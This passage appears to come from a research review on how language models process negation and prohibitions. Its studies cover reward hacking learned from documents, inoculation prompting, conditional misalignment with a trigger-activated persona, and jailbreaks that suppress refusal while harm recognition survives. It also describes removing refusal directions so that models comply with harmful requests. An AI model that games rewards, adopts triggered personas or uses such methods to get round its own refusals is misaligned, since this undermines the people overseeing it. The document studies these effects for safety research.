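Models can respond to "not" almost every time and still get about half the answers wrong. Zhou and colleagues counted a model as accurate when it scored the right answer above the wrong one, and as sensitive when "not" moved the scores in the right direction at all. For example, a model might score "frog" 8 points above "dog" when asked for an amphibian, and 2 points above "dog" when asked for an animal that is not an amphibian. The "not" reduces the gap by 6 points, but the model still scores the wrong answer higher.

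Across six base models, sensitivity ranged from 95.1% to 97.8%, but accuracy on negated prompts ranged from 45.2% to 57.6%. Accuracy on the versions without "not" was above 91%.

The researchers attribute the errors to a shortcut in the middle-to-late layers, where attention heads promote words that usually go with "amphibian" whether or not a "not" came before it. Switching off attention at the final position from a chosen layer onwards raised Llama's accuracy from 50.5% to 67.8% and Mistral's from 45.2% to 65.9%. In OLMo 2, a model with published pretraining checkpoints, accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply early in training and then partly recovered, as one would expect if the model learned the shortcut early.

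Yoon and colleagues instead attribute the failure to the correction itself, which is too weak or promotes the answer it should exclude. The two explanations are compatible, since a weak correction and a strong shortcut would produce the same mistake. Neither fix works completely. With the shortcut heads switched off, the most accurate model reached only 68.7%, even though the researchers picked the best layer for each model. With the correction strengthened, Gemma still repeated its answer in 57.6% of failed cases.

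The two papers are harder to reconcile on where the alternative answer comes from. In Zhou and colleagues' examples, it depends on what the prompt excludes, but Yoon and colleagues found neurons that promote the same answers whatever the prompt excludes. The choice of prompts may explain some of the difference. "Not a gas" leaves liquids and solids, so there is an obvious concept to construct, but "not the capital of Spain" leaves every other city in the world. With no particular alternative to construct, a model might well default to an answer that those neurons promote.

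Research on GPT-2 Small, an older and much smaller model, gives another reason to doubt that there is one fixed "not" component. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) found that a few attention heads in layers 4 to 6 had most of the influence on how the model handled negation. Removing them raised the score for negation failure on the researchers' own sentences but slightly lowered it on an outside set. Removing a component that simply meant "not" should have had the same effect on both.

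### Being told not to say a word

The instruction "Do not say California" is closer to a prohibition than the question "What is not the capital of Spain?" In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) told Llama 2 chat models to answer truthfully in one word but never to say a forbidden word. They asked, for example, which state the Golden Gate Bridge is in. Forbidding the correct answer cut its odds by a factor of more than 1,000 on average, compared with forbidding an incorrect one. The analysis left out facts for which the factor was below 100, so it covers only prohibitions that work.

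The researchers divided the smallest model into 1,057 components, each of which adds something to the final activation. Starting with the most influential components, they copied them from runs where the correct answer was forbidden into runs where a different word was forbidden. They needed 35 components to reproduce the full suppression. The larger models needed 36 and 34, so the number hardly changed with size.

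These components did not all work the same way. The most influential head gave 57.1% of its attention to the forbidden word, while another of the 35 gave it 0.04%. Wang and colleagues describe the mechanism as closer to "messy heuristics" than to a simple algorithm. They confused the model by describing it as an assistant "from California" while forbidding only the irrelevant word "floor". The probability that it correctly answered "California" fell from 96.3% to 17.7%.

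This is evidence against a single component carrying the prohibition, but one signal could still control all 35 components. The method measures only what each component adds directly to the final activation, not what drives the component. Gemma's negation signal also acts through many later components. Still, the suppressing heads attended more to the forbidden word when it was the correct answer, so they must have been responding to more than the instruction.

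Some components worked against the instruction by making the forbidden word more likely. Wang and colleagues call them Waluigi components, after Nardo's essay. The name slightly overstates the evidence, because the components may only stop the suppression from overshooting, leaving the forbidden word with a probability of one in a thousand instead of one in a hundred thousand. The Waluigi effect also concerns what training does, and this experiment did not compare the models with versions without chat training.

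*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tests more directly whether prohibitions backfire, by measuring whether naming a forbidden word makes it more likely. It reports that naming the word raised its probability in just over a quarter of the cases where a model said it anyway. In another 39.9% of these failures, the instruction lowered the word's probability, but not by enough, and in the rest it made little difference. The paper suggests forbidding a category ("Do not mention any cities") to avoid naming the word.

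A language model told to avoid a concept may stop mentioning it but still write text that leans towards it. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026), instructions to avoid a concept cut explicit mentions to zero, from a background rate of 10.0% in prompts that said nothing about it. The text still drifted towards the concept, even when the instruction had described it without naming it. The drift was small, with a standardised effect size of 0.19, and fell far short of the prohibited behaviour returning.

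### Stated positions under negated wording

Negation can also change the moral position a model appears to hold. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) asked 16 models to agree or disagree with proposals about 14 dilemmas. In one dilemma, a repairman could rob a store to pay for his daughter's surgery. In one version the proposal was that he should rob it, and in another that he should not. Two more versions mentioned the goal of saving his daughter.

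Elkins and Chun counted agreement with "should" and disagreement with "should not" as endorsing the robbery. Their Negation Sensitivity Index is the highest endorsement rate across the four versions minus the lowest, so 0 means the rate stayed the same and 1 means it reversed completely. The index ranged from 0.18 for GPT-5.1 to 0.86 for two small open models, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.71. Letting a model reason may help, since Grok 4.1 scored 0.20 with reasoning and 0.47 without.

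The four small open models mostly disagreed with the proposals, whether or not they contained the word "not". They agreed with 24% of the "should" proposals and 23% of the "should not" proposals. Because disagreeing with a "should not" proposal counts as endorsing the action, the models appeared to endorse the actions 24% of the time under "should" and 77% under "should not". The raw answers suggest that this gap came from a tendency to disagree rather than a preference for forbidden actions.

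The American commercial models were more consistent overall, although their apparent endorsement of the robbery rose from 40% to 98%. Some of this inconsistency arises because the models were forced to choose. Disagreeing that someone should not do something is weaker than saying that they should, and when human coders read 102 responses that counted as endorsements, they judged that 39 were not. In 13% of all the responses they coded, the model's reasoning contradicted its decision.

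Elkins and Chun point out that their prompts ask for judgements rather than give instructions. A model that can't decide whether the repairman should rob the store might still reliably obey an instruction not to help him.

### Prompts and trained prohibitions

In all these experiments, the negation is in the prompt, so researchers can remove it and see what changes. Refusal training doesn't add a word that they could remove in the same way, so the natural comparison is with the same model before that training. The two versions may differ in many other ways.

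A model's trained refusals could also be independent of how it handles "not". It might handle the word badly and still refuse dangerous requests reliably, because refusal training need not involve the word. Or it might handle "not" as a single clear signal but refuse based on something else, such as recognising a harmful topic. The refusal direction is a better place to look for a trained prohibition.

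## What models learn from training that says "don't"

Developers can discourage a behaviour by labelling examples of it as bad, or by choosing a training objective meant to make it less likely. Both methods can instead make the behaviour more likely. But asking a model to misbehave during training can leave it better behaved afterwards.

### Warnings as something to imitate

Enkhbayar trained a model on insecure code with warnings, and it learned to write the warnings too. All of its test outputs contained the warning format from the training data, as one would expect if it had learned to imitate that kind of document.

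The models seem to have learned to write insecure code mostly from the code itself. Models fine-tuned only on prose descriptions of the vulnerabilities wrote insecure code 33.3% of the time, and those fine-tuned only on passing references, such as in news stories or fiction about hacking, did so 23.3% of the time. The rate was 16.7% before fine-tuning and 10% after fine-tuning on secure code.

Enkhbayar reports no statistically significant difference between the rates with warnings (76.7%) and without them (83.3%), but this doesn't show that the warnings had no effect. All six rates are multiples of 1/30, which suggests that each may be based on about 30 outputs. A test on so few outputs could easily miss a true reduction of 20 percentage points.

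To see why the warnings failed, Enkhbayar used a sparse autoencoder to examine a different small model, Gemma 2 2B. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations down into features that are easier to interpret. One feature, associated with code execution, had a strength of 150 to 180 when the model wrote insecure code, with or without a warning, and less than 20 when it wrote secure code. A classifier trained on insecure code without warnings also recognised insecure code with warnings. Enkhbayar concludes that the model does not separate describing a vulnerability from producing one.

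That conclusion is too strong. The model was writing insecure code in both cases, so we would expect it to represent the code in much the same way, as the single-negation claim also predicts. A better test would look for whatever differs between the two cases and check whether it suppresses the insecure code. Judging by the outputs, the model learned the warning as text, and the warning did very little to suppress the code.

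Enkhbayar also set four related features to zero while the model wrote code, which left the rate of insecure code at 88%. Holding the same features at zero during fine-tuning brought the rate down to 0%. The learned behaviour evidently did not depend on those four features when the model was writing code.

### Documents that call reward hacks false

Reward hacking means scoring well in training without doing the intended task, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. An informal experiment in 2026 tested whether a model can learn to reward hack from documents that describe the hacks as false. The researcher fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, on documents about reward hacks, and another copy on the same documents with warnings added at the beginning and end. The researcher then trained both copies on 93 coding problems with faulty tests,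 using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. A third copy had the same reinforcement learning but no fine-tuning on documents.

When asked about reward hacking in general, both copies that had read the documents mentioned the specific hacks far more often than the third copy did. This does not show that they ignored the warnings, because reading that a hack doesn't work still teaches the reader what the hack is.

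Their behaviour during reinforcement learning is more informative. The copy trained on plain documents and the copy trained on documents with warnings hacked at broadly similar rates, while the copy trained on no documents did not learn to hack. The model seems to have learned about the hacks from the documents, but the warnings had little effect.

But the evidence is thin. Each group had only two runs, and the hacking rates varied between runs. All the problems had the same kind of fault, an off-by-one error, so the environment was very narrow. The copy without documents spent most of its training learning to format its answers and keep them short, which may have left it little chance to discover a hack.

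The models also mostly cheated in an easier way that the documents didn't describe, by writing the expected test answers straight into the code. The documents may therefore have taught them only that cheating was an option, since a warning about one trick gives little guidance on others.

The researcher also measured misaligned behaviour before reinforcement learning began. The original model scored 0.023. Copies trained on warnings scored 0.147 and 0.073 in two runs, and copies trained on plain documents scored 0.062 and 0.142. The difference between runs was larger than any difference the warnings made.

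### Where the probability of a rejected answer goes

A training objective can penalise an answer directly, which a warning in the text cannot do. In preference training, each example has a prompt, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. A popular method called direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to increase the gap

ln P(y⁺) − ln P(y⁻)

The gap can grow even if both answers become less likely. Suppose each starts with a probability of 40%, and training reduces the preferred answer to 20% and the rejected one to 2%. The preferred answer is now ten times as likely as the rejected one, so training has gone well by DPO's measure. But the total probability of all other answers has risen from 20% to 78%, and DPO's objective doesn't specify what those answers should be.

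Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the fall in the preferred answer's probability likelihood displacement. They trained small models on a single prompt with one-word answers and recorded which words became more likely. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred word's probability during training, averaged over ten runs:

| Model | Preferred word | Rejected word | Probability of preferred word | Words that gained |
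|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes, and "No" after a space |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah, no |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | sure, Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes |

When the two words had opposite meanings, as in the last row, the probability went to other spellings of the preferred word. When they had similar meanings, some of it went to words that meant the opposite.

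A model scores each possible next word by taking the dot product of its final activation and a vector for that word. Training it to prefer "No" to "Never" pushes the activation in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". Other words' scores also rise, and they rise more the more closely those words' vectors align with that direction.

Suppose the vectors are (−1, 1) for "No", (−2, 0) for "Never" and (1, 1) for "Yes", where the first number measures how affirmative a word is. The difference between "No" and "Never" is (1, 1). A step in that direction changes the score of "Never" by −2, "No" by 0 and "Yes" by +2. "Never" is the more negative of the two words, so moving away from it means moving towards "Yes". (Training also adjusts the word vectors, which this example ignores.)

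The same thing can happen with refusals. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. They had each model write two answers to every request and marked refusals as better than compliance. The training made both models refuse less. On the training requests, Llama 3 8B's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma 2B's from 80.5% to 54.8%, with similar falls on requests outside the training set.

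The models had already refused most of the requests, so for more than 70% of them both answers in the pair were refusals. In those cases, the training pushed the model away from one refusal and towards a very similar one, as with "No" and "Never". Training only on pairs of refusals lowered the refusal rate, and so did training only on pairs of compliant answers.

Nardo's critic could not see what in preference training would make the opposite behaviour more likely. Likelihood displacement is one mechanism that can do this, even though nothing rewards that behaviour. It can make a model comply with harmful requests more readily after refusal training than before, which looks like good evidence for the Waluigi effect.

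However, the cause seems to be the choice of pairs. To measure how similar two answers are, Razin and colleagues add up the model's activations over each one, giving H⁺ for the preferred answer and H⁻ for the rejected one, and compute

H⁺·H⁻ − H⁺·H⁺

Higher scores were associated with larger falls in the preferred answer's probability. When the researchers kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, DPO raised the refusal rate. If training a model to refuse always strengthened a hidden compliant character, filtering the pairs should not have fixed the problem.

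### Releasing rejected passwords

Preference training can also teach a model something about the rejected answers. In 2023, a researcher used DPO to make 2,560 random passwords less likely in Pythia-160M, a very small language model. The researcher then trained the model to produce 95% of those passwords after a prefix meaning "reverse", and checked whether the other 5% also became more likely.

This is close to a direct test of the single-negation claim. If the model had stored every password with one shared "not", learning to reverse it for most of the passwords should have made the model reveal the rest. The held-out passwords did become more likely, but only slightly. Each password had 16 symbols drawn from a set of 26, so a blind guess had a 3.8% chance of getting any one symbol right. The model's average probability for the correct symbol was 4.3%, about 13% higher in relative terms.

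The effect was consistent across eight runs but appeared only in some models. It also required the "reverse" prefix and the first half of the network to be frozen. So a model can learn a forbidden string from training that only discourages it, and can to some extent apply a learned reversal to strings it never practised reversing. But if the model had learned one shared negation, the effect should have been far larger.

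### Asking for the bad behaviour

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on flawed examples and added an instruction to each prompt asking for the flaw instead of warning against it. For instance, they trained a model on code that passed the one visible test but failed the others, with an instruction to write exactly that kind of code. They then tested the model without the instruction.

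The models learned less of the bad behaviour but still learned most of the useful skill. Qwen 2 7B was trained only on cheating solutions, but with two of the four instructions it wrote more correct code than before training. It could still learn from those examples to follow instructions and write valid Python. The method also reduced agreement with users' wrong answers in mathematics, hostility in replies to Reddit posts, and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. Unrelated instructions, such as one not to write any C#, worked much less well.

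A model can learn less of a bad behaviour without learning the good one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* tested the method on a version of the mathematics task rebuilt to prevent shortcuts. The models rarely both rejected the user's false claim and gave the right answer.

### Why asking for it might work

The proposed reason is that fine-tuning changes a model less when the model already gives the training answer a high probability. If a model gives the next word a probability p, training pushes that word's score up in proportion to 1 − p. A word in a cheating answer might have a probability of 0.05 under an ordinary prompt, which makes the push proportional to 0.95. If an instruction to cheat raises the probability to 0.9, the push is proportional to only 0.1, so training should do much less to make the model cheat in general.

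Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested this in a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. They first taught a small Qwen model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. Then they trained it on answers in capitalised Spanish, with the prompt "You are Bob." This prompt reduced how much the model learned to speak Spanish by about as much as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish did. The prompt doesn't mention Spanish, so it must have worked through what the model had learned to expect of Bob. A similar test with a character called Alice, who wrote in capitals, gave a weaker result.

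Wichers and colleagues also found that instructions that brought out more of the bad behaviour before training tended to prevent more of it afterwards, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four cases. In a fifth case, none of the instructions made the untrained Qwen 2 model cheat, but they still worked. The explanation also doesn't easily account for why "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

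Another explanation is that the model learns the bad behaviour in full but ties it to the training prompt. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) found that irrelevant prompts, such as a fact about bismuth, also suppressed a trait in some experiments. When they replaced the fixed inoculation prompt with thousands of rephrasings, models usually showed more of the wanted trait, but often more of the unwanted one too. They conclude that ties to the prompt explain part of inoculation's effect, but they could not say how much. Each result came from a single training run.

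Ties to the prompt are probably only part of the explanation. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault such as insecure code makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. Strong inoculation prompts reduced it from about 7% of answers to 0.2 or 0.3%, and prompts that asked for the trait worked better than placebo prompts. Some of the protection remained even when the inoculation prompt was present at test time, which would be surprising if the prompt had only become a trigger for the bad behaviour.

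Telling a model not to cheat makes cheating more unexpected. If misalignment depends on how unexpected the cheating is, training the model to cheat anyway should make it more misaligned. Anthropic found this in reinforcement learning, where models told not to cheat became more misaligned once they learned to cheat. A later attempt to reproduce the effect with ordinary fine-tuning found no increase in misalignment, and the most strongly worded prohibition seemed to reduce it slightly.

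The tie between a behaviour and its prompt might also explain why Enkhbayar's warnings had so little effect. A behaviour tied to an inoculation prompt becomes less likely when the user leaves that prompt out. But Enkhbayar's model wrote the warnings itself, so the cue for insecure code was always there.

### Calling the behaviour back

If a model has learned to link a behaviour to an instruction, giving the instruction again should bring the behaviour back. Wichers and colleagues tested this on six models. Two followed instructions to misbehave more readily than models trained on the same data without inoculation. The other four showed no clear increase, and the model trained on Reddit replies was less hostile when asked to be mean.

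In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found a much stronger effect. They trained GPT-4.1 on 90 harmless-looking answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a prompt used the same formatting as the 90 answers. They then inoculated ten models by adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training. When tested without that instruction, seven of the ten called themselves Hitler at most 1% of the time. With it, the rate was close to 100% in the nine models where inoculation had worked.

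The instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back at substantial rates. Models' tendency to mishandle "not" in prompts can't fully explain this, because models trained without inoculation showed no consistent response to the same prompts. The inoculated models seem to have learned to respond to wording that resembles the training prompt, rather than learning a logical condition, which should have distinguished a request for the behaviour from an instruction to avoid it.

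With the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never claimed to be Hitler and others did so 90% of the time. A different inoculation prompt, about answering like a well-known person from the twentieth century, removed the persona in every run, and only very similar prompts brought it back.

Other experiments found the same weakness. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tied misbehaviour to an invented word, but negating the prompt that contained the word often still produced the misbehaviour. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), by Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, tried to restrict misbehaviour to prompts with a password. The correct password produced the most misbehaviour, but some still appeared with a wrong password or none.

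Dubiński and colleagues also tested the idea that a model has nothing to learn from behaviour it already expects. They had GPT-4.1 write obviously false answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt, then trained it on those answers with the same prompt. They dropped any answer containing a word that began with "a", so that the model had something harmless to learn. If the idea were right, this training should not have made the model any worse, because the prompt already accounted for the lies. But when the model was given the same prompt with unrelated questions, about 12% of its answers were misaligned, compared with about 22% for a version trained on another model's lies. Prompts that were only similar, or that asked for right answers, no longer triggered misalignment. Training on answers the model already expected therefore reduced the problem substantially but did not remove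 it.

Consistency training teaches a model to answer the same way with and without a cue. Gautam and Shah (2026) report in *Sealing Conditional Misalignment in Inoculation Prompting* that this training reduces the misbehaviour that an inoculation prompt can still trigger.

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replaced the inoculation prompt with an adapter, a small set of extra weights. They trained the adapter to produce the bad behaviour, attached it while the model learned from the flawed data, and then removed it. In three experiments, prompts such as "You are not a malicious, evil assistant" brought the behaviour back in models trained with an inoculation prompt. The simplest kind of adapter left no new triggers like these. An automated search also failed to find any, though the researchers call this weak evidence. However, the model kept less of the behaviour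 they wanted it to learn.

An adapter filled with random numbers did almost nothing, so the effect depended on the adapter carrying the unwanted behaviour. Here, one removable component held much of what the model would otherwise have learned, but only because the researchers had built it that way before training.

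## How refusal is represented inside a model

A single direction in a chat model, called the refusal direction, affects refusals on many harmful subjects, and the model can still do most other things without it. It behaves more like a signal to refuse than like a negation, though it is the closest thing to a stored "not" that anyone has found in a chat model. Later studies have found other directions that also control refusal.

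### Removing and adding the direction

Arditi and colleagues found the direction by comparing average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Averaging cancels much of what is particular to each request. A phishing email and a forged prescription have little in common except that both are harmful and a model would refuse to write either, so the average should mainly reflect those two properties.

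The experiments covered 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, using 100 harmful instructions from the JailbreakBench benchmark and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Removing the direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. In Llama 3 8B, removing it cut the refusal rate on harmful instructions from 95% to 1%. The share of safe replies fell from 97% to 15%, so after removal about one reply in seven was safe but not a refusal.

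Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that removing the refusal direction lowered the scores of all seven models they tried on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions. Gemma 2 2B, for example, fell from 55.8 to 47.8. They also searched for refusal directions with a method that penalised any change in replies to harmless prompts. Removing those directions lowered the scores by 40% less on average, so the original direction probably contains something besides refusal.

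The single-negation claim predicts that one component encodes the prohibition and that changing that component alone restores the behaviour. These results fit both predictions and held in every model tested. They support the claim more directly than any other finding about refusal.

However, the direction seems to represent "refuse" rather than "not". Adding it to a request for a cake recipe makes the model apologise rather than reverse the meaning of the request. Adding more of it also makes refusal more likely, whereas a second "not" should cancel the first. Removing the direction would stop the refusals even if the model had no representation of negation.

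If the direction triggered an amplified tendency to decline politely, that would explain the results equally well. Arditi and colleagues caution that the meaning of the direction is unclear.

### Where the direction comes from

The refusal direction should already be present in the pretrained base model if refusal training amplifies an existing tendency, but not if it adds a new component.

*Base LLMs refuse too*, a 2024 forum post by Kissane and colleagues, gives evidence that chat training amplifies a tendency to refuse that base models already have. Base models refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, compared with 90% and 3% for chat models. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, the refusal direction controlled refusals before and after chat training. The researchers could also use a direction from a chat model to cause or prevent refusals in a base model. Arditi and colleagues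 also found the direction in base models.

Web text collected since late 2022 contains ChatGPT's replies, so a recent base model may have learned to refuse from ChatGPT's refusals. Kissane and colleagues also examined LLaMA 1 7B, whose training data predates ChatGPT, and found evidence against this explanation.

Two later studies found little continuity between the refusal directions of base and chat models. In one example from *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B refused a request. Removing the chat model's refusal direction made it comply, but removing the base model's direction had no effect. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared the two directions in the open model OLMo 3. Their cosine similarity was 0.155, so they share only about 2% of their squared length. This was roughly twice what a matched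 comparison would produce by chance. Over 13 checkpoints late in pretraining, the base model's direction settled into its final form but came no closer to the chat model's.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies tested different things. Kissane and colleagues took a direction from a chat model and tried it in a base model, while the later studies took the base model's direction and looked for it in the chat model. If training keeps a weak old trigger for refusal and adds a stronger one, the chat model's direction could work in both models while the base model's direction has little effect in the chat model. Training would then have both amplified something and added something, and neither change would have to involve a negation.

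### One control over many kinds of refusal

Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to safety, such as when someone asks a chatbot to look at a photograph it can't see or asks what it had for breakfast. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, by Joad and colleagues at the Qatar Computing Research Institute, compares 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. The things refused include hate speech, help with crimes, unqualified professional advice, incomplete questions, questions that treat the model as human, and harmless requests that models wrongly refuse.

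The researchers computed a direction for each kind of refusal from 32 prompts that called for refusal and 32 that did not. In Gemma, pairs of directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were almost perpendicular. Safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of incomplete or impossible requests.

Even so, adding almost any of the directions had nearly the same effect. The test set contained 200 prompts, chosen so that each unedited model refused exactly half the harmful ones and half the harmless ones. Gemma refused all 200 prompts when the hate speech direction was added. It refused all the harmful prompts and 97% of the harmless ones with the direction for questions that treat the model as human.

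Once a model refuses nearly everything, the directions can't differ much in how often they cause refusals. But the researchers report the same trade-off at lower strengths, although the non-safety directions took effect more gradually. The direction for incomplete requests was a clear exception, with essentially no effect on Qwen's refusal rates, which stayed at 50% and 47%.

The wording did change with the direction. The direction for questions that treat the model as human produced replies stressing that it was not a person, and the one for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. Directions from one of the safety datasets led to moral judgements and professional disclaimers.

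Removing directions exposed more of a difference. Without the safety direction, the models' safety refusals collapsed, but refusal rates for four non-safety kinds stayed at roughly 0.3 to 0.5. The next table gives the share of refused prompts, from a pool covering all the kinds, that each model stopped refusing when the researchers removed a given direction:

| Source of the direction | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
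|---|---|---|---|
| General safety requests | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Help with crimes | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Harmless requests wrongly refused | 73.5% | 32.9% | 4.0% |
| Questions that treat the model as human | 1.3% | 19.5% | 0.4% |
| A mixture of all 11 kinds | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

A simple model could explain why a mixture works so much better than its ingredients. Suppose the direction for each kind of refusal is the sum of two perpendicular parts of equal length: a part s that all kinds share, and a part t of its own. If the t parts are also perpendicular to each other, the directions for two kinds, s + t₁ and s + t₂, have a cosine similarity of 0.5, which is in the middle of the range that the researchers measured.

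Adding either direction adds the same amount of s, so both make refusal more likely to the same degree, and the t parts affect only the wording. Removal is less even. If the activation is s + t₂, removing the direction s + t₁ leaves

½s − ½t₁ + t₂

Suppose the direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal is the sum of a shared part, s, and a part specific to that kind, t₁ to t₁₁, with all the parts equal in length and at right angles to each other. Removing the first kind's direction, s + t₁, from the second's, s + t₂, leaves half of s, which may be enough for the model to refuse. Averaging all 11 directions keeps s at full strength but shrinks each t to an eleventh, and removing that average from s + t₂ removes all of s. A single direction can therefore control refusal even when refusal has several components, provided that each component contains some of s.

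The researchers found more direct evidence that different kinds of refusal share part of their representation by breaking down activations in Gemma and Llama with sparse autoencoders. For each kind of refusal, they identified the features that were most selectively active when the model refused. A small set of features recurred across kinds, while a larger set appeared in only one or a few. Strengthening ten of these features per kind raised refusal rates, and strengthening random features had much weaker effects.

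The simple model does not explain everything in the table. If the shared part were always the same size, the effects of single directions would not range from almost zero to 73.5%. The simple model also does not easily explain why removing the safety direction made safety refusals collapse but flipped only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals across the wider pool. The result for the mixture is more secure, because the effect was large in all three models.

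### Several directions that control refusal

The original method took the difference between two averages, which is a single vector, so it could find only one direction at a time. Wollschläger and colleagues instead searched for any direction that met two requirements. Adding more of it had to make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it had to make the model answer harmful requests without changing its replies to harmless ones.

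They found whole regions of such directions, which they call refusal cones. A cone contains every vector made by adding non-negative multiples of a few perpendicular basis directions. With (1, 0) and (0, 1) as the basis, for example, the cone contains (3, 1) but not (−1, 1). Negative multiples would let one direction work against another.

All the models tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, had refusal cones of up to five dimensions. But a cone's least effective directions became less effective as dimensions were added. In Gemma 2 2B, the benefit levelled off at four dimensions. Larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions, perhaps because their activations are longer lists of numbers (5,120 in the largest model, compared with 1,536 in the smallest), which leaves more room for separate directions.

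A cone with several dimensions does not prove that a model has several refusal mechanisms, because its perpendicular basis directions can still affect each other as activations pass through later layers. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other also became weaker in the later layers.

They therefore adopted a stricter test, under which two directions are independent only if removing either one does not change the strength of the other at any layer. Several refusal directions passed, although each new one was less effective than those before it. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several of these directions together had a greater effect than removing one, and removing four or more had a greater effect than removing the original refusal direction. Removing several directions computed by the original method at different layers did not produce a similar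 increase.

The search might have found directions that disrupt refusal when edited but play no part in the model's normal operation. To check this, the researchers generated additions to harmful prompts that would weaken one of the independent directions. The model complied with the altered prompts 36% of the time, about as often as when the direction was removed. This shows that text can affect the direction. It is weaker evidence that weakening the direction caused the compliance, because the researchers also optimised the additions to produce compliant answers.

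The directions may also be less distinct than they appear. The search trained all of them towards the same target answers, which the researchers had produced by removing or adding the original refusal direction. They acknowledge that this may have made separate mechanisms harder to find.

The independent directions seem to contribute to a combined refusal signal rather than act as backups for one another. If one could produce refusal without the other, removing either alone would change nothing. Suppose a model refuses when its refusal signals add up to at least 10, and three components supply 4 each. Removing any one of them reduces the total from 12 to 8, so the model complies. So if removing one component stops a model from refusing, that doesn't show that it was the only component involved.

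### Recognising harm without refusing

The original refusal direction could represent harm, refusal or both. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguished the two using cases where a model complied with a harmful request or refused a harmless one. If an activation represents harm, it should be much the same for harmful requests whether or not the model refuses them.

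Zhao and colleagues compared a model's internal representations of requests at the end of the user's instruction and at the end of the whole prompt, after the formatting that follows the instruction. At the end of the instruction, harmful requests that the model accepted resembled harmful requests that it refused. At the end of the prompt, they resembled harmless requests that it accepted. The model had apparently represented the harm by the end of the instruction, and its decision to accept or refuse by the end of the prompt. The pattern for harm appeared only at the last word of the instruction.

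The researchers then computed a harmfulness direction at the first place and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates alone could not show how the two differed.

To separate the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, Zhao and colleagues asked models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the permitted answers. Models normally answered "No" for a request to make a cake. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For a request to make a bomb, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No".

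The wording of this test is a problem because "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal. The refusal direction may have kept the answer at "No" just by making that word more likely. A reader commenting on the researchers' forum post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, pointed out that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by directly prompting words that models have learned to use in refusals. If so, it is even less like a logical negation. The result for the harmfulness direction is harder to explain as a prompt for refusal words, since that direction causes refusals in ordinary prompts but produced "Certainly" here.

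A model may therefore recognise a request as harmful and still not refuse it. This seems to happen with some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Zhao and colleagues found that certain jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed strong. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests also had little effect on their internal representation of harm.

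The researchers used the surviving signal to build a detector. On prompts that use persuasion to get harmful answers from Qwen 2, it classified 75% correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to spot unsafe text. *HARC* (2026) instead describes a fine-tuning method that ties the harmfulness and refusal directions together, and reports better safety with no loss of general ability.

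The separation partly fits the single-negation claim, because stopping a refusal can leave much of the model's processing intact. Zhao and colleagues found that the recognition of harm survived, but they did not test whether the forbidden answer was also present and only negated. Their results suggest that the model first registers harm, then produces a refusal signal, then writes the refusal. A jailbreak can block the refusal signal without affecting the recognition of harm.

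### What sets off a refusal

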